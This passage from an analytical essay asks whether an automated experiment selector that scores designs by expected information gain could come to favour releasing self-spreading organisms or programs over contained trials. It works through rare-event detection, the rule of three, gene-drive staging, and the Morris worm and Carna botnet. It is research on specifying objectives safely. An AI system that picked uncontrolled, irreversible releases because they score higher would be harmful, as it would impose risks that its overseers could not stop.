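The staff say that plot A did better. This provides 0 bits about the company's question, because plot A is equally likely to contain either grass. Opening the envelope then provides 1 bit, which answers the question. Neither observation is useful without the other, as in the earlier example of two coins.

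A thousand more pairs of plots labeled by the same coin toss would still provide no information until somebody opened the envelope.

Uncalibrated instruments are a milder and more common case. A soil moisture probe might have an unknown offset that is typically ten times as large as the differences in moisture the company cares about, and random error about as large as those differences. A single reading would then provide 0.007 bits about the moisture and a test of the probe in soil of known moisture would provide none, but together they would provide 0.29 bits.

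In these examples, the valuable second observation is a different kind from the first. Identical copies can also show rising returns if the question is about how the copies resemble one another. Suppose leaves can be green or blue, with equal probability. The company wants to know whether all the seedlings from one parent share a single color or each gets its color at random, and it considers the two possibilities equally likely. The first seedling provides no information. The second adds 0.31 bits, because two different colors would rule out a shared color. The third adds 0.24 bits and the fourth 0.17.

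In the seedling example, the expected gain per observation stops rising by the second seedling. In the earlier example, which asks whether an odd number of plants carry a gene, the rise can last until the final plant is counted. But Kujala proves that for any question with a finite number of answers, the expected gain per trial tends to zero, whatever experiments the researcher chooses, because the total gain is limited and an endless series of sizable gains would exceed that limit.

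Rising returns are harder to rule out if the selector's score measures improvement in decisions instead of bits of information. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), also by Krause and Guestrin, shows that the value of information for a decision need not be submodular even when the observations are conditionally independent. A decision-maker may need several observations before changing a decision.

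Suppose the company is 90% sure that the old variety is better and cares only about picking the right one. One reading that favors the new grass, from an 80% reliable plot, would raise its confidence in the new grass from 10% to 31%, and it would still pick the old one. The first plot alone is therefore worth nothing, because no result could change the company's choice. Two favorable readings would raise its confidence to 64%, so with two plots its expected accuracy rises from 90% to 92.8%. A third plot raises it to 94.4%. If value were measured in bits of information instead, the first plot would be worth the most.

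A selector that values experiments by how much they improve decisions could therefore underrate a small trial and prefer a larger one. But the advantage of more observations can end early. Krause and Guestrin tested their method on a building's lighting controls, using a score that combined occupants' comfort with energy use. One well-timed reading per sensor per day did nearly as well as ten.

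## Questions about rare events

Suppose the seed company asks again whether its new grass is ever poisonous to cattle. It thinks it equally likely that no plant is poisonous and that one in a million is. Finding a single poisonous plant would settle the question, but the company learns almost nothing from a plant that passes the test, because nearly every plant would pass in either case.

If poisonous plants occur with frequency f, the chance that a trial of n plants misses them all is q = (1 − f)ⁿ. Finding one removes all the uncertainty, so whatever uncertainty remains on average comes from trials that find nothing. Before the trial, the company gives that outcome a probability of (1 + q)/2. Afterwards, it would put the chance that poisonous plants occur at q/(1 + q). The formula is therefore

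expected gain = 1 − (1 + q)/2 × H(q/(1 + q))

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is yes with probability x.

| Plants tested | Chance of missing the event if it is real | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0005 bits |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.05 bits |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.43 bits |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.86 bits |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.9996 bits |

For small trials the gain is close to nf/2 bits, because there is a one-half chance that poisonous plants exist, a chance of about nf that the trial then contains one, and a gain of one bit if it does. The gain therefore rises in almost a straight line until n approaches 1/f, here a million. Each plant adds slightly less than the one before it, but the decline is slow at first. The hundred-thousandth plant adds 97% as much as the first, and the millionth still adds 70%. Twenty plants gave 0.95 bits about the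 unlabeled sack of seed, but gaining as much on this question takes about 4.4 million.

If the company has room for 10,000 plants behind its fence, a contained trial provides 0.005 bits. A grass that spread until the company could test ten million plants would provide nearly the whole bit. The reply to the worry about spreading fails here because its second premise, that a contained experiment of ordinary size already comes close to the ceiling, is false. A selector choosing between only these two designs would have a strong reason to pick the one that spreads.

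The table also assumes that nothing else makes the grass poisonous. If a fungus already poisons ten plants in a million, the company has to distinguish a rate of ten in a million from a rate of eleven, and finding one poisonous plant is no longer conclusive. Based on the Chernoff distance, the uncertainty would then fall about 80 times more slowly.

### What a run of nothing rules out

A researcher who makes n observations without seeing an event can say with 95% confidence that its frequency is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It holds because an event with frequency f has a probability of about e^(−nf) of never appearing in n observations, and this probability drops to 5% when nf is about 3.

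Drug safety researchers use this rule when a trial turns up no cases of a side effect they are worried about. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it then, and it also works for subgroups such as one sex or age group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns against reading "no events" as "safe" without asking how hard the investigators looked.

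The rule can also help set the size of a study. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had liver trouble, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug.

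The seed company would need three million harmless plants to rule out a frequency of one poisonous plant in a million, and thirty million to rule out one in ten million. If the hypothesis set contains ever lower frequencies, no trial is large enough to show that poisonous plants never occur. The remedy is similar to the one for quantities on a continuous scale. The designer has to decide the lowest frequency that matters and leave anything rarer out of the score.

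### What the answer is worth

The rarity of the event determines how many observations the company needs, but not the maximum information they can provide. If the company thinks there is only a 1% chance that the event occurs at all, the ceiling is 0.08 bits, as it was for harm to bees, and a million plants would provide 0.046. A single ordinary plot provides six times as much on an evenly balanced question about drought. A selector that ranks experiments by bits would therefore rank the poison search low, and would favor huge samples only for rare events that the company considers a serious possibility.

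A designer who finds this ranking perverse, because dead cattle matter more than most things a seed company could learn, can score experiments by how much they improve decisions instead. This *value of information* has its own ceiling, the *expected value of perfect information*:

EVPI = expected payoff if the truth is known before choosing − expected payoff of the best choice now

Suppose selling the grass would earn $10 million if it is harmless and lose $500 million if it produces poisonous plants. With a 1% chance of poison, selling is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = $4.9 million on average, which is more than the $0 from not selling. If the company knew beforehand whether the grass was harmless, it would sell only harmless grass and expect 0.99 × 10 = $9.9 million. The EVPI is the difference, $5 million.

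Another question is whether customers prefer green or blue packets. Each is equally likely, and choosing the right color would earn an extra $200,000. This question has a full bit of uncertainty, but its EVPI is only $100,000. Its maximum score is about twelve times that of the poison question in bits, but only one fiftieth in dollars.

Testing more plants increases the dollar value of the experiment much as it increases the information gained in bits. Testing 100,000 plants would be worth about $0.5 million and testing a million about $3.2 million, before subtracting the cost of the tests. Testing could not be worth more than $5 million, however many plants were tested.

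This limit stops rising once the possible loss exceeds $990 million. Above that point, the company would refuse to sell without more information, and with perfect information it could recover only the $9.9 million it expected to forgo. The EVPI stays at $9.9 million even if the loss is $1 trillion, provided the company has a safe alternative, which here is not selling.

Information also has to arrive in time to prevent the loss. If the company learned about the poison by releasing the grass across the region, it would already have suffered that loss. The release would carry a 1% chance of losing $500 million, an expected cost of $5 million, which cancels everything the answer could be worth. A selector that counts the value of information but not the harm done by the experiment would overvalue the release.

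### A side effect found after mass vaccination

In medicine, some harms have been so rare that only wide use was likely to reveal them. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* gives US figures for the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. By June 2022, more than 17 million people had received a first dose, and doctors had confirmed 60 cases among them of a syndrome that combines blood clots with a low platelet count, or 3.53 cases per million doses. Nine of the patients died.

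A trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 people would have had about a 7% chance of including even one case. If investigators had considered "no risk" and "this risk" equally likely, the trial would have provided 0.035 bits of information. Seventeen million doses provided nearly all of the one bit needed to settle the question.

Recognizing the syndrome was a separate problem, because people also get clots without any vaccine. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* describes the reports on AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. By early April 2021, European doctors had reported 169 clots in brain veins and 53 in abdominal veins among 34 million recipients. Those numbers could have been within the normal range, but the patients also had low platelet counts, which was unusual. Several countries suspended the vaccine.

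The rule of three can be applied to the second dose of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which more than 1.5 million Americans received with no reported cases of the syndrome. The rule gives an upper limit of about 2 per million. The published figure is 2.41, because the usual two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end. At the first-dose rate, we would expect about five cases, so the second dose was probably safer for those who took it. But they were a selected group, since anyone who had developed the syndrome after the first dose was unlikely to come back for another.

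Even a rate measured in mass use can hold in only one place. In South Africa, doctors reported two cases, both mild, among more than 9.5 million people who received the same dose, which is about a seventeenth of the American rate.

This search required giving the vaccine to many people, but it did not require a vaccine that spreads by itself. Health workers gave each dose, mainly to prevent disease, and the information about clots was a by-product. They could also stop giving doses, which would not have halted a vaccine that spread from person to person. Several regulators recommended a temporary suspension in April 2021, according to *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers*.

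### Citrate use in closed flasks

The bacterium *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of it in a medium with a little glucose and a lot of citrate. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, report that the first population to evolve a way to use the citrate did so only after more than 30,000 generations, although each population had undergone billions of mutations by then. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one of the twelve to have done so after 30 years.

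The laboratory nearly missed the evolution of cells that could grow on citrate. Blount (2011) recounts in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that a colleague noticed an unusually cloudy flask in January 2003. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory restarted the population from a frozen sample. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too, and tests showed that the cells were growing on citrate.

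Blount then reran the experiment from frozen samples taken at different times. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 2.8 trillion. He also found none among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often, because earlier mutations had made the final step more likely. A researcher who kept testing more cells of the original strain would have spent a lot of effort on cells that were less likely to produce citrate users.

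Bacteria copy themselves, so this search reached its scale the same way a spreading artifact would. But every copy stayed in a flask, where the laboratory could count it, freeze it or throw it away.

### Proton decay

Several theories that try to unify the forces of physics predict that protons eventually decay. *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* (Takhistov, 2026) traces the search for this decay back to 1954, when physicists showed that a proton's lifetime exceeds about 10²² years. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so physicists can't wait for a particular proton to decay and instead watch an enormous number of protons at once.

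The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan is a tank of 50,000 tons of very pure water, 1,000 meters under a mountain. More than 11,000 light sensors watch for the flash that a decaying proton would produce. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) analyzed data from 1996 to 2018. They found no candidates for the decay that many of the theories favor, and had expected 0.59 false alarms from particles created in the atmosphere. They concluded with 90% confidence that a proton would take more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on average to decay in this way.

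Takhistov gives the standard formula for such limits:

lifetime limit = (proton-years observed × share of decays detected) / (number of decays the data still allow)

The data cover about 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years, and the detector would identify about 37% of decays. When no decays are seen, the expected number of detections could still be as high as 2.3 at 90% confidence. Multiplying the proton-years by 37% and dividing by 2.3 gives a lower limit on the proton's lifetime of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, the same as the published limit. This is the rule of three, with 2.3 in place of 3 because physicists here use 90% confidence instead of 95%.

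Searches for other kinds of decay have also found nothing beyond the expected background. The most recent are *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) and *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026). The next detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, is a larger tank with more than eight times the sensitive mass, and it will begin operating in 2028, according to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026). *Understanding the impact of nuclear effects on proton decay searches* (2026) projects that ten years of data should extend the search to lifetimes of about 10³⁵ years.

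Stars contain vastly more protons than any tank, yet the *Ad Astra White Paper* puts astronomical observations orders of magnitude behind the laboratory limits. Physicists can learn more from a modest number of protons if they can watch them closely.

### Substitutes for release

The cheapest substitute is often a larger trial in the same enclosure. At a thousand seedlings per square meter, ten million grass plants fit into one hectare. If the company's test can detect one poisonous plant in a ground-up batch of a thousand, 10,000 tests would be enough to check them all. Events as rare as one in a million are very hard to study in trials on people or oak trees, but practical to study with seeds, cells and runs of a computer program.

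Some of the observations needed may already exist. Takhistov describes early searches for proton decay that examined old ores for decay products, which would have built up over millions or billions of years. The company could likewise look through stored samples from earlier trials, or through decades of veterinary records if it already sells a close relative of the new grass.

Researchers can also make the event more frequent. If drought or a particular parent line raised the rate of poisonous plants from one in a million to one in a thousand, 10,000 plants would provide the same 0.9996 bits as ten million ordinary ones. Similarly, the rare event was more frequent in Blount's later bacteria than in the original strain. However, the company would have to know that the special conditions raise the rate. If poison appears only in ordinary weather, a drought trial with no poisonous plants would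 be falsely reassuring.

Studying those most at risk works in the same way, though the reduction in the number of people needed can be modest. *A systematic review of vaccine-induced thrombotic thrombocytopenia* found that 72% of the 157 patients who developed the syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine were women. If half of those who received the vaccine were women, their risk was 1.44 times the average, and a study of women alone would need about 30% fewer people, which is still millions. Investigators also learned who was getting ill only after cases had appeared.

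Testing the mechanism directly saves the most observations. Blount describes an experiment from 1998, five years before the cloudy flask, in which researchers made *E. coli* produce large amounts of its own citrate transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell. The bacteria could then use citrate in the presence of oxygen, so the researchers showed that the change was possible without having to wait for a rare mutation.

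The 1998 experiment did not show how often the change would happen by itself, or that it would work equally well in every strain. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that Lenski's strain needs a mutation to switch on a second transporter before it can get the full benefit of citrate. The strain used in the 1998 experiment does not need that mutation.

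For the vaccines, a mechanism test mainly helped doctors to recognize cases. *Hematological Questions in Personalized Management of COVID-19 Vaccination* reports that patients with the syndrome test positive for antibodies against a platelet protein, which helps to distinguish their clots from ordinary ones. The test greatly reduces the background of unrelated clots, but it can only identify a case after someone has become ill. None of the substitutes would have replaced mass use in this case.

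The doctors of 2021 were not looking for this syndrome until patients turned up with it, but a selector gives a large sample no credit for surprises that its hypothesis set leaves out. A rare event can lead it to choose a large sample only if somebody, or the selector's own model, has already put that event in the set. An event described well enough to be included is often described well enough to suggest a contained test, such as grinding up seedlings to look for a known toxin. But the set could also include something as vague as "the grass does some rare harm", with no particular toxin to look for and no obvious conditions that would make the harm more common.

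## Questions about whole populations and about spread itself

Suppose the seed company asks what share of a meadow its new grass will cover once it has finished competing with the plants already there. That share describes the whole meadow rather than any single plant, so each meadow counts as one observation, whether it contains a thousand plants or a billion. Measuring more of one meadow gives a more precise estimate of its share, but reveals little about the next meadow, which has different soil, insects and grazing.

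Questions about whole populations may not be the exception to the reply that they are supposed to be, because letting a grass spread may fail to answer them, just as studying one fenced plot may.

### Many copies in one population

Let the typical share be the average over all the meadows where the company might sell the grass. Each meadow's own share differs from the typical one with variance τ², and each square meter differs from its meadow's share with variance σ². Before the trial, the company's uncertainty about the typical share has variance v. If all of these are normally distributed and the company measures n square meters in each of K separate meadows,

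expected gain = ½ log₂ [ 1 + K × v / (τ² + σ²/n) ]

This is a *two-level model*, in which values vary both between populations and within them. Taking more measurements in each meadow shrinks σ²/n towards zero but does not change τ², much as extra copies do not reduce a shared error.

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for the company's uncertainty about the typical share, 10 points for differences between meadows, and 20 points for differences between square meters within a meadow.

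| Separate meadows | Square meters measured in each | Expected gain about the typical share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 bits |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.499 bits |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.5 bits |
| 20 | 1 | 1.16 bits |
| 20 | 10 | 1.97 bits |
| 20 | unlimited | 2.20 bits |

One square meter in each of twenty meadows provides more than twice as much information as every square meter of a single meadow.

Now suppose the company releases the grass and it spreads around the world, with seed and pollen moving freely between fields. The grass then forms one enormous population, which can provide at most 0.5 bits about how such populations typically turn out, while twenty closed meadows can provide up to 2.2 bits.

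These figures depend on how much populations differ. If meadows differed by only 1 point instead of 10, a single population could provide 3.3 bits about the typical share. But one large fenced meadow would provide nearly all of that, so the worldwide release would still have no real advantage.

The release provides more information if the grass ends up in many places that have no contact with one another, such as islands or isolated valleys. In the original example, a hundred separate populations can provide 3.3 bits and ten thousand can provide 6.6. A selector with room for only twenty fenced meadows would then have a reason to prefer letting the grass spread. But if the grass reached every valley, the company would have no valley without it left for comparison.

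Medical researchers face the same limit in cluster randomized trials, which assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) works through a trial of a rapid test for a streptococcus infection during labor. About 60% of the women would normally receive antibiotics, and the investigators wanted to detect a fall of 15 percentage points. If they could assign women individually, they would need 228 in each arm of the trial. But women in the same hospital tend to receive similar treatment, with a correlation of about 0.03, so the trial needs at least seven hospitals in each arm, however many women each one enrolls.

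| Hospitals in each arm | Women needed per hospital | Women needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,383 | 19,362 |
| 9 | 103 | 1,854 |
| 15 | 28 | 840 |

Each of these designs has a 90% chance of detecting the fall. Adding two hospitals to each arm reduces the number of women needed by more than 17,000. By a rule of thumb from Hemming and colleagues, a trial with one hospital more than the minimum in each arm needs at most 228 women per hospital, the number an individually randomized trial would need per arm. Enrolling more than 228 women per hospital can therefore reduce the number of hospitals needed by at most one per arm. The investigators settled on ten hospitals in each arm, with about 85 women per hospital.

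A trial in Singapore used a very large number of insects but few populations. ScienceBlog's *Singapore fought dengue by releasing more mosquitoes* describes how researchers randomly chose eight of 15 clusters of high-rise housing and released male mosquitoes there. The males carried a bacterium that keeps their wild mates' eggs from hatching. The comparison clusters later had roughly seven times as many adult females in their traps as the release clusters, and about three times as many dengue cases.

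These differences are large, but ScienceBlog warns that luck may have played a part because the trial had only 15 clusters. Releasing ten times as many mosquitoes in the same eight clusters would not have reduced that risk. The method also shows that an experiment can change a whole population without releasing anything that spreads. The males left no offspring with wild females, so the researchers had to release more twice a week for about two years and could have stopped at any time.

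### Variety of conditions

The company may still learn something from a spreading grass that it can't learn from a fenced meadow, because the grass reaches conditions the company has not tried. The benefit comes from the variety of those conditions, so small plots on several farms can provide it too, just as they can help when an error comes from the soil of one field.

Suppose the grass behaves differently in one kind of soil, found on 5% of farms, and the company does not know which kind it is. If it picked 20 farms at random, it would have a 64% chance of including at least one with that soil. With 59 farms, the chance would be 95%. If it already suspected that soil mattered, it could choose one farm for each soil type and would need fewer farms.

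A spreading grass does not reach a random sample of conditions. It might follow roads and rivers and miss the dry hills altogether. If the company later found no grass on a hill, it would not know whether the plants had died there or the seed had never arrived, unless it had sown the seed there itself.

Choosing sites deliberately also has a weakness, because the company can only choose from the conditions it thinks of. A grass that spreads might reach a salt marsh that nobody would have listed. But a selector will not choose to spread the grass for this reason unless its model already allows for unlisted conditions that matter.

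Several groups are developing genetically modified mosquitoes to fight malaria, but how well these work depends a good deal on local conditions. Think Global Health, an online magazine, notes that a modification that works well against one mosquito species may have little effect where other species carry most of the disease. It calls for evidence from African settings. Researchers could get some of that evidence from caged mosquitoes of different local species. To learn how much each species contributes to malaria in a given district, they would need to survey wild mosquitoes, which they can do without releasing any mosquitoes.

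### Measuring spread in small groups

Researchers can learn a lot about how fast something would spread without letting it spread. Much of the answer depends on what each individual does, which they can observe in a closed space.

The most important quantity is the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new cases each case causes when nothing limits the spread. For the grass, it is the average number of new plants each plant leaves in the next generation. The population tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

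Suppose the number of new plants per parent follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so after observing n parents the company can estimate R with

standard error = √(R/n)

If R is 2, observing 200 parents gives a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1. If the company's initial uncertainty about R had a standard deviation of 1, those 200 parents would provide about 3.3 bits. Gaining another 3.3 bits would require 20,000 parents in total, which would reduce the standard error to 0.01.

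Often the company only needs to know whether the grass will spread at all. If the only possibilities were R = 0.5 and R = 2, equally likely, each additional parent observed would eventually leave about 78% of the remaining uncertainty, making it about as informative as a drought plot. Twenty parents would provide more than 0.99 bits.

Real spread is often less even than the Poisson model assumes. Suppose 74% of plants leave no offspring and a few leave dozens. Under the negative binomial distribution, a common model of uneven spread, R could still be 2, but the variance would be 42 instead of 2. The standard error after 200 parents would be 0.46, and the company would need 4,200 parents to reduce it to 0.1. The company might need a bigger field for that many plants, but it could still run the experiment without a release.

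Veterinary researchers routinely measure R in small groups of animals by putting infected animals in a room with healthy ones and recording which healthy ones fall ill. Hu, Gonzales and Gubbins (2017), in *Bayesian inference of epidemiological parameters from transmission experiments*, reanalyzed several of these studies. In one, 24 lambs lived in six rooms, each with two lambs infected with foot-and-mouth disease and two healthy ones. Three of the twelve healthy lambs caught the disease. The estimate of R was 1.43, but the 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 3.04, so the experiment did not settle whether an outbreak among lambs would grow or die out.

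A similar experiment on pigs gave a clearer result. All 25 exposed, unvaccinated pigs became infected, and R was about 8.5 (interval 4.3 to 14.9). For vaccinated pigs, R was 1.7 (interval 0.7 to 2.9). The intervals do not overlap, so the experiment showed that vaccination greatly reduces spread, but not whether it would stop an outbreak. Comparisons like this are one of the best uses of containment, because the effect of being in a small room cancels out if it changes transmission by the same proportion in both groups.

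Small groups are a particular problem in experiments on fast-spreading diseases, because the researchers run out of healthy animals. If every animal catches the disease, the researchers know that R is high but not how high. Hu and colleagues point out that an older method, which uses only the final number of infected animals, estimates R as infinite in such cases. Their own method also uses the timing of the infections, so it can give a finite estimate.

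A rate measured in a small group may not apply to a large one. Thomas, Bouma and Klinkenberg (2011) tested this with laying hens in *A comparison of transmission characteristics of Salmonella enterica serovar Enteritidis*. They measured how *Salmonella* passed between two hens in a cage, used the result to simulate outbreaks in flocks of 200, and compared the simulations with three real flocks of that size. They found no significant difference between pairs and flocks, and concluded that small experiments might be a guide to what happens on farms.

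The comparison depended on how Thomas and colleagues thought the bacteria spread. If infection passes directly from bird to bird, all of an infected hen's contacts in a pair are with the other hen, but if it passes through droppings, half of the exposure falls on the infected hen herself. The two assumptions differ by a factor of two in a pair but by only half a percent in a flock of 200. They assumed spread through droppings because *Salmonella* spreads through the environment. With the wrong assumption, even a very precise measurement in pairs could have given an estimate for a flock that was wrong by a factor of two.

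Containment can also change the spread that an experiment is meant to measure. *Sample Size Considerations for One-to-One Animal Transmission Studies* stresses that R depends on the pathogen, its hosts and their surroundings together, so a laboratory value does not carry over directly to other settings. In one human trial, for example, Lai, Sobhani and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating modes of influenza transmission (EMIT-2)*, brought together five people with natural flu infections and 11 healthy volunteers in a poorly ventilated hotel room. None of the volunteers caught flu during 23 sessions of games, conversation and exercise, which lasted 82 hours in total.

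Zero infections among 11 people is compatible with a risk of up to about 24% for each of them. Lai and colleagues also give several reasons to be cautious about the result. The infected volunteers coughed little, the healthy ones may have had some immunity, and fans mixed the air so thoroughly that nobody sat in a concentrated stream of exhaled air. They recommend future trials over several seasons, with younger volunteers, people who cough, and rooms where the air moves more normally. A selector would learn more from changing the room in this way than from repeating the experiment many times in the same room.

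### Staged testing of gene drives

Gene drive researchers have thought carefully about how to test something that is meant to spread. A *gene drive* is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release even if its carriers have fewer offspring. Some groups want to use gene drives to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes, and others want to stop the mosquitoes from carrying the parasite.

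The World Health Organization recommends testing genetically modified mosquitoes in four phases, which GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* summarizes. Phase 1 takes place indoors, in laboratories and small cages. Phase 2 moves to large outdoor cages or isolated places. In Phase 3, researchers release mosquitoes in the open to measure the effect on disease, and in Phase 4 they monitor the mosquitoes once they are in regular use. Researchers may have to repeat a phase before moving on, and each step needs regulators' permission and local communities' agreement.

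But for a self-sustaining gene drive, GeneConvene says it may be more realistic to think of a continuum of expanding releases. The first open release could grow into the next stage without anyone deciding that it should. This makes the contained stages more valuable, since they may be researchers' last chance to respond to a bad result by simply stopping.

In *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) kept six populations of mosquitoes in indoor cages of 4.7 cubic meters, about 300 times the volume of the cages in an earlier test. The mosquitoes could swarm, rest and search for food much as they do in the wild, and several generations lived side by side. The researchers added a gene drive to four of the cages that makes females sterile if they inherit it from both parents. The drive started at a frequency of 12.5% in two of these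 cages and 25% in the other two.

All four populations with the drive collapsed after 245 to 311 days. The two without it still produced more than 10,000 eggs on average in the last month. The researchers found no mutation that would have let the mosquitoes resist the drive and still reproduce.

A computer model based mainly on the small cages had already predicted the outcome almost as well as a model fitted to the large ones. The small cages seem to have come close to the point where more observations would add little about whether the drive would eliminate a caged population. The large cages were still useful for checking whether more natural behavior would stop the drive from spreading. They also showed a two-week rhythm in its spread that the model had not predicted.

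The large cages were more informative about some things than others. Females that inherited the drive from their fathers had about 35% of normal fertility, with an interval from 17% to 57%. For females that inherited it from their mothers, Hammond and colleagues remained about as uncertain after nearly a year as they had been at the start. There were few such females, so their fertility hardly affected what happened in the cages. A bigger population of the same kind would have contained more of them, but isolating some and counting their eggs would probably take much less work.

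Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild by March 2026, according to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered*, published that month. The research consortium hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports the same target for another project, Transmission Zero. In a contained trial, Transmission Zero gave local mosquitoes traits that stop the malaria parasite from developing, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*.

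Governments may slow or stop these plans. Adegoke (2025) reports in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* that Burkina Faso closed Target Malaria's operations there on August 22, 2025 and said that all samples would be destroyed. According to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*, the government later terminated the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Once a gene drive is established in the wild, however, a government could not have it destroyed as it can laboratory samples.

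### What containment cannot show

Some questions about spread remain open even after good contained experiments, partly because a small change in the rate of spread can greatly change the outcome. If each plant leaves an average of 0.95 new plants, a population founded by a single plant should total about 20 plants on average before it dies out. If each leaves 1.05, the population has about a 9% chance of never dying out.

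Observing about 2,000 parents would provide 0.95 bits about which of these two rates is correct, and a large fenced trial could observe that many. But if the fence itself changed the rate by 10%, for example by keeping out deer, no number of parents observed behind it would distinguish the rates. The company would need to know how much the fence affects the rate, and building a better fence would not necessarily provide that information.

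Population size can also have thresholds. Plants that depend on pollen from their neighbors may do well in a crowded plot but fail when a few seeds land far from other plants. The company could test this by planting at different densities. It would be harder to test a threshold that depends on a whole region, such as the number of farms that must grow the grass before a pest adapts to it.

Long-distance spread is also hard to measure in a fenced trial, because the fence stops the journeys the company wants to know about. Rare long journeys can determine how fast a plant crosses a continent. The company could kill seeds with heat, mark them with dye, and count how many turn up on trucks, on boots and in birds. It could then measure in a fenced plot how often live seeds grow after being exposed to the conditions of such journeys. Together these measurements would give an estimate of long-distance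 spread, although the company might miss routes it had not thought to check.

Evolution is probably the hardest of these to study in containment, because a large population produces more mutations than a small one. Suppose the four mosquito cages together had given resistance a million chances to arise. If none appeared, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to three in a million. A wild population with a billion chances in each generation could then produce up to 3,000 resistant mosquitoes per generation. Bacteria can reach such numbers in flasks, as in the searches for citrate use, but researchers cannot keep a billion mosquitoes in cages. They can look for resistant variants that already exist in wild mosquitoes, or create suspected ones in the laboratory and test them.

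The second premise of the reply can fail for these questions, and a release may then have a higher expected information gain than the alternatives. If the selector scores by expected information gain, its designer would need something other than the ceiling to prevent the release.

### Questions that the experiment creates

The answers to the questions so far did not depend on which experiment the company chose. A selector might also face questions whose answers are uncertain only because of its choice. Suppose its hypothesis set includes every possible answer to "Which of the region's 1,000 valleys will contain the new grass in ten years?" If the company keeps the grass behind a fence that never fails, the answer is certain to be none of them, so there is nothing to learn.

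If each valley independently has an even chance of being reached, releasing the grass instead creates 1,000 bits of uncertainty. A survey ten years later would remove all of it. A selector that credits the release with that reduction would score the release at 1,000 bits, compared with at most one bit for the drought question. But after the survey, the company would be no more certain about the fate of the grass than if it had kept the fence, because the survey would only remove uncertainty that the release had created.

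This is consistent with the ceiling. Lindley's measure uses the same prior for every experiment, so all candidates share one ceiling, whereas here the prior depends on the experiment and each candidate has its own. Observing an experiment's consequences can yield a higher score when they are more unpredictable, so a bound of this kind would not discourage spread.

A designer can check for this by asking whether running a different experiment would change the probability of any hypothesis before the results arrive. If so, that hypothesis describes a consequence of the experiment and should not be in the set used for scoring. The drought question passes because planting more grass does not affect whether the new variety survives drought better than the old one.

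The check does not remove every version of the problem. The company could rephrase the question as "Which valleys would the grass reach if we released it?" It is uncertain about this even if it never releases anything, so the prior no longer depends on the experiment. But most of the answer may still be useless. Suppose the company considers every share of valleys from 0 to 1 equally likely, and chance alone determines which valleys make up that share. A complete map of the 1,000 valleys would then have about 726 bits of entropy. Only about 4.4 of those bits would be information about the share, and the other 721 or so would record where the grass happened to go this time.

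Those 4.4 bits might help the company decide about another grass in another region, but they would come too late for the decision to release this one. A designer could therefore restrict the hypothesis set to lasting facts, such as the share of valleys reached, and leave out the path of any particular release. This lowers the score from hundreds of bits to a few, which a contained experiment has a better chance of matching.

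### Two programs that were said to measure the internet

Two programs that spread across the internet show how much or how little copies can add to a measurement. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said his aim was to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, though people often say he wanted to measure the internet's size.

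Whatever the aim, the program did not produce a count. Some of its code seemed intended to send reports to a machine at Berkeley, but programmers who took the program apart found that this code did not work. People still quote a figure of 6,000 infected computers. According to Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, it came from somebody's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

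Morris had also greatly underestimated how often the program would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and many of them slowed down or stopped working. He tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A test on a few computers disconnected from the network would probably have revealed the mistake.

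The second program did produce a measurement. In 2012 an anonymous researcher installed software on about 420,000 poorly secured devices, mostly home routers and similar equipment, and used this network, which became known as the Carna botnet, to survey the internet. *Internet Census 2012*, published in 2013, reported that about 420 million internet addresses had replied to a simple message used to check whether a device is there.

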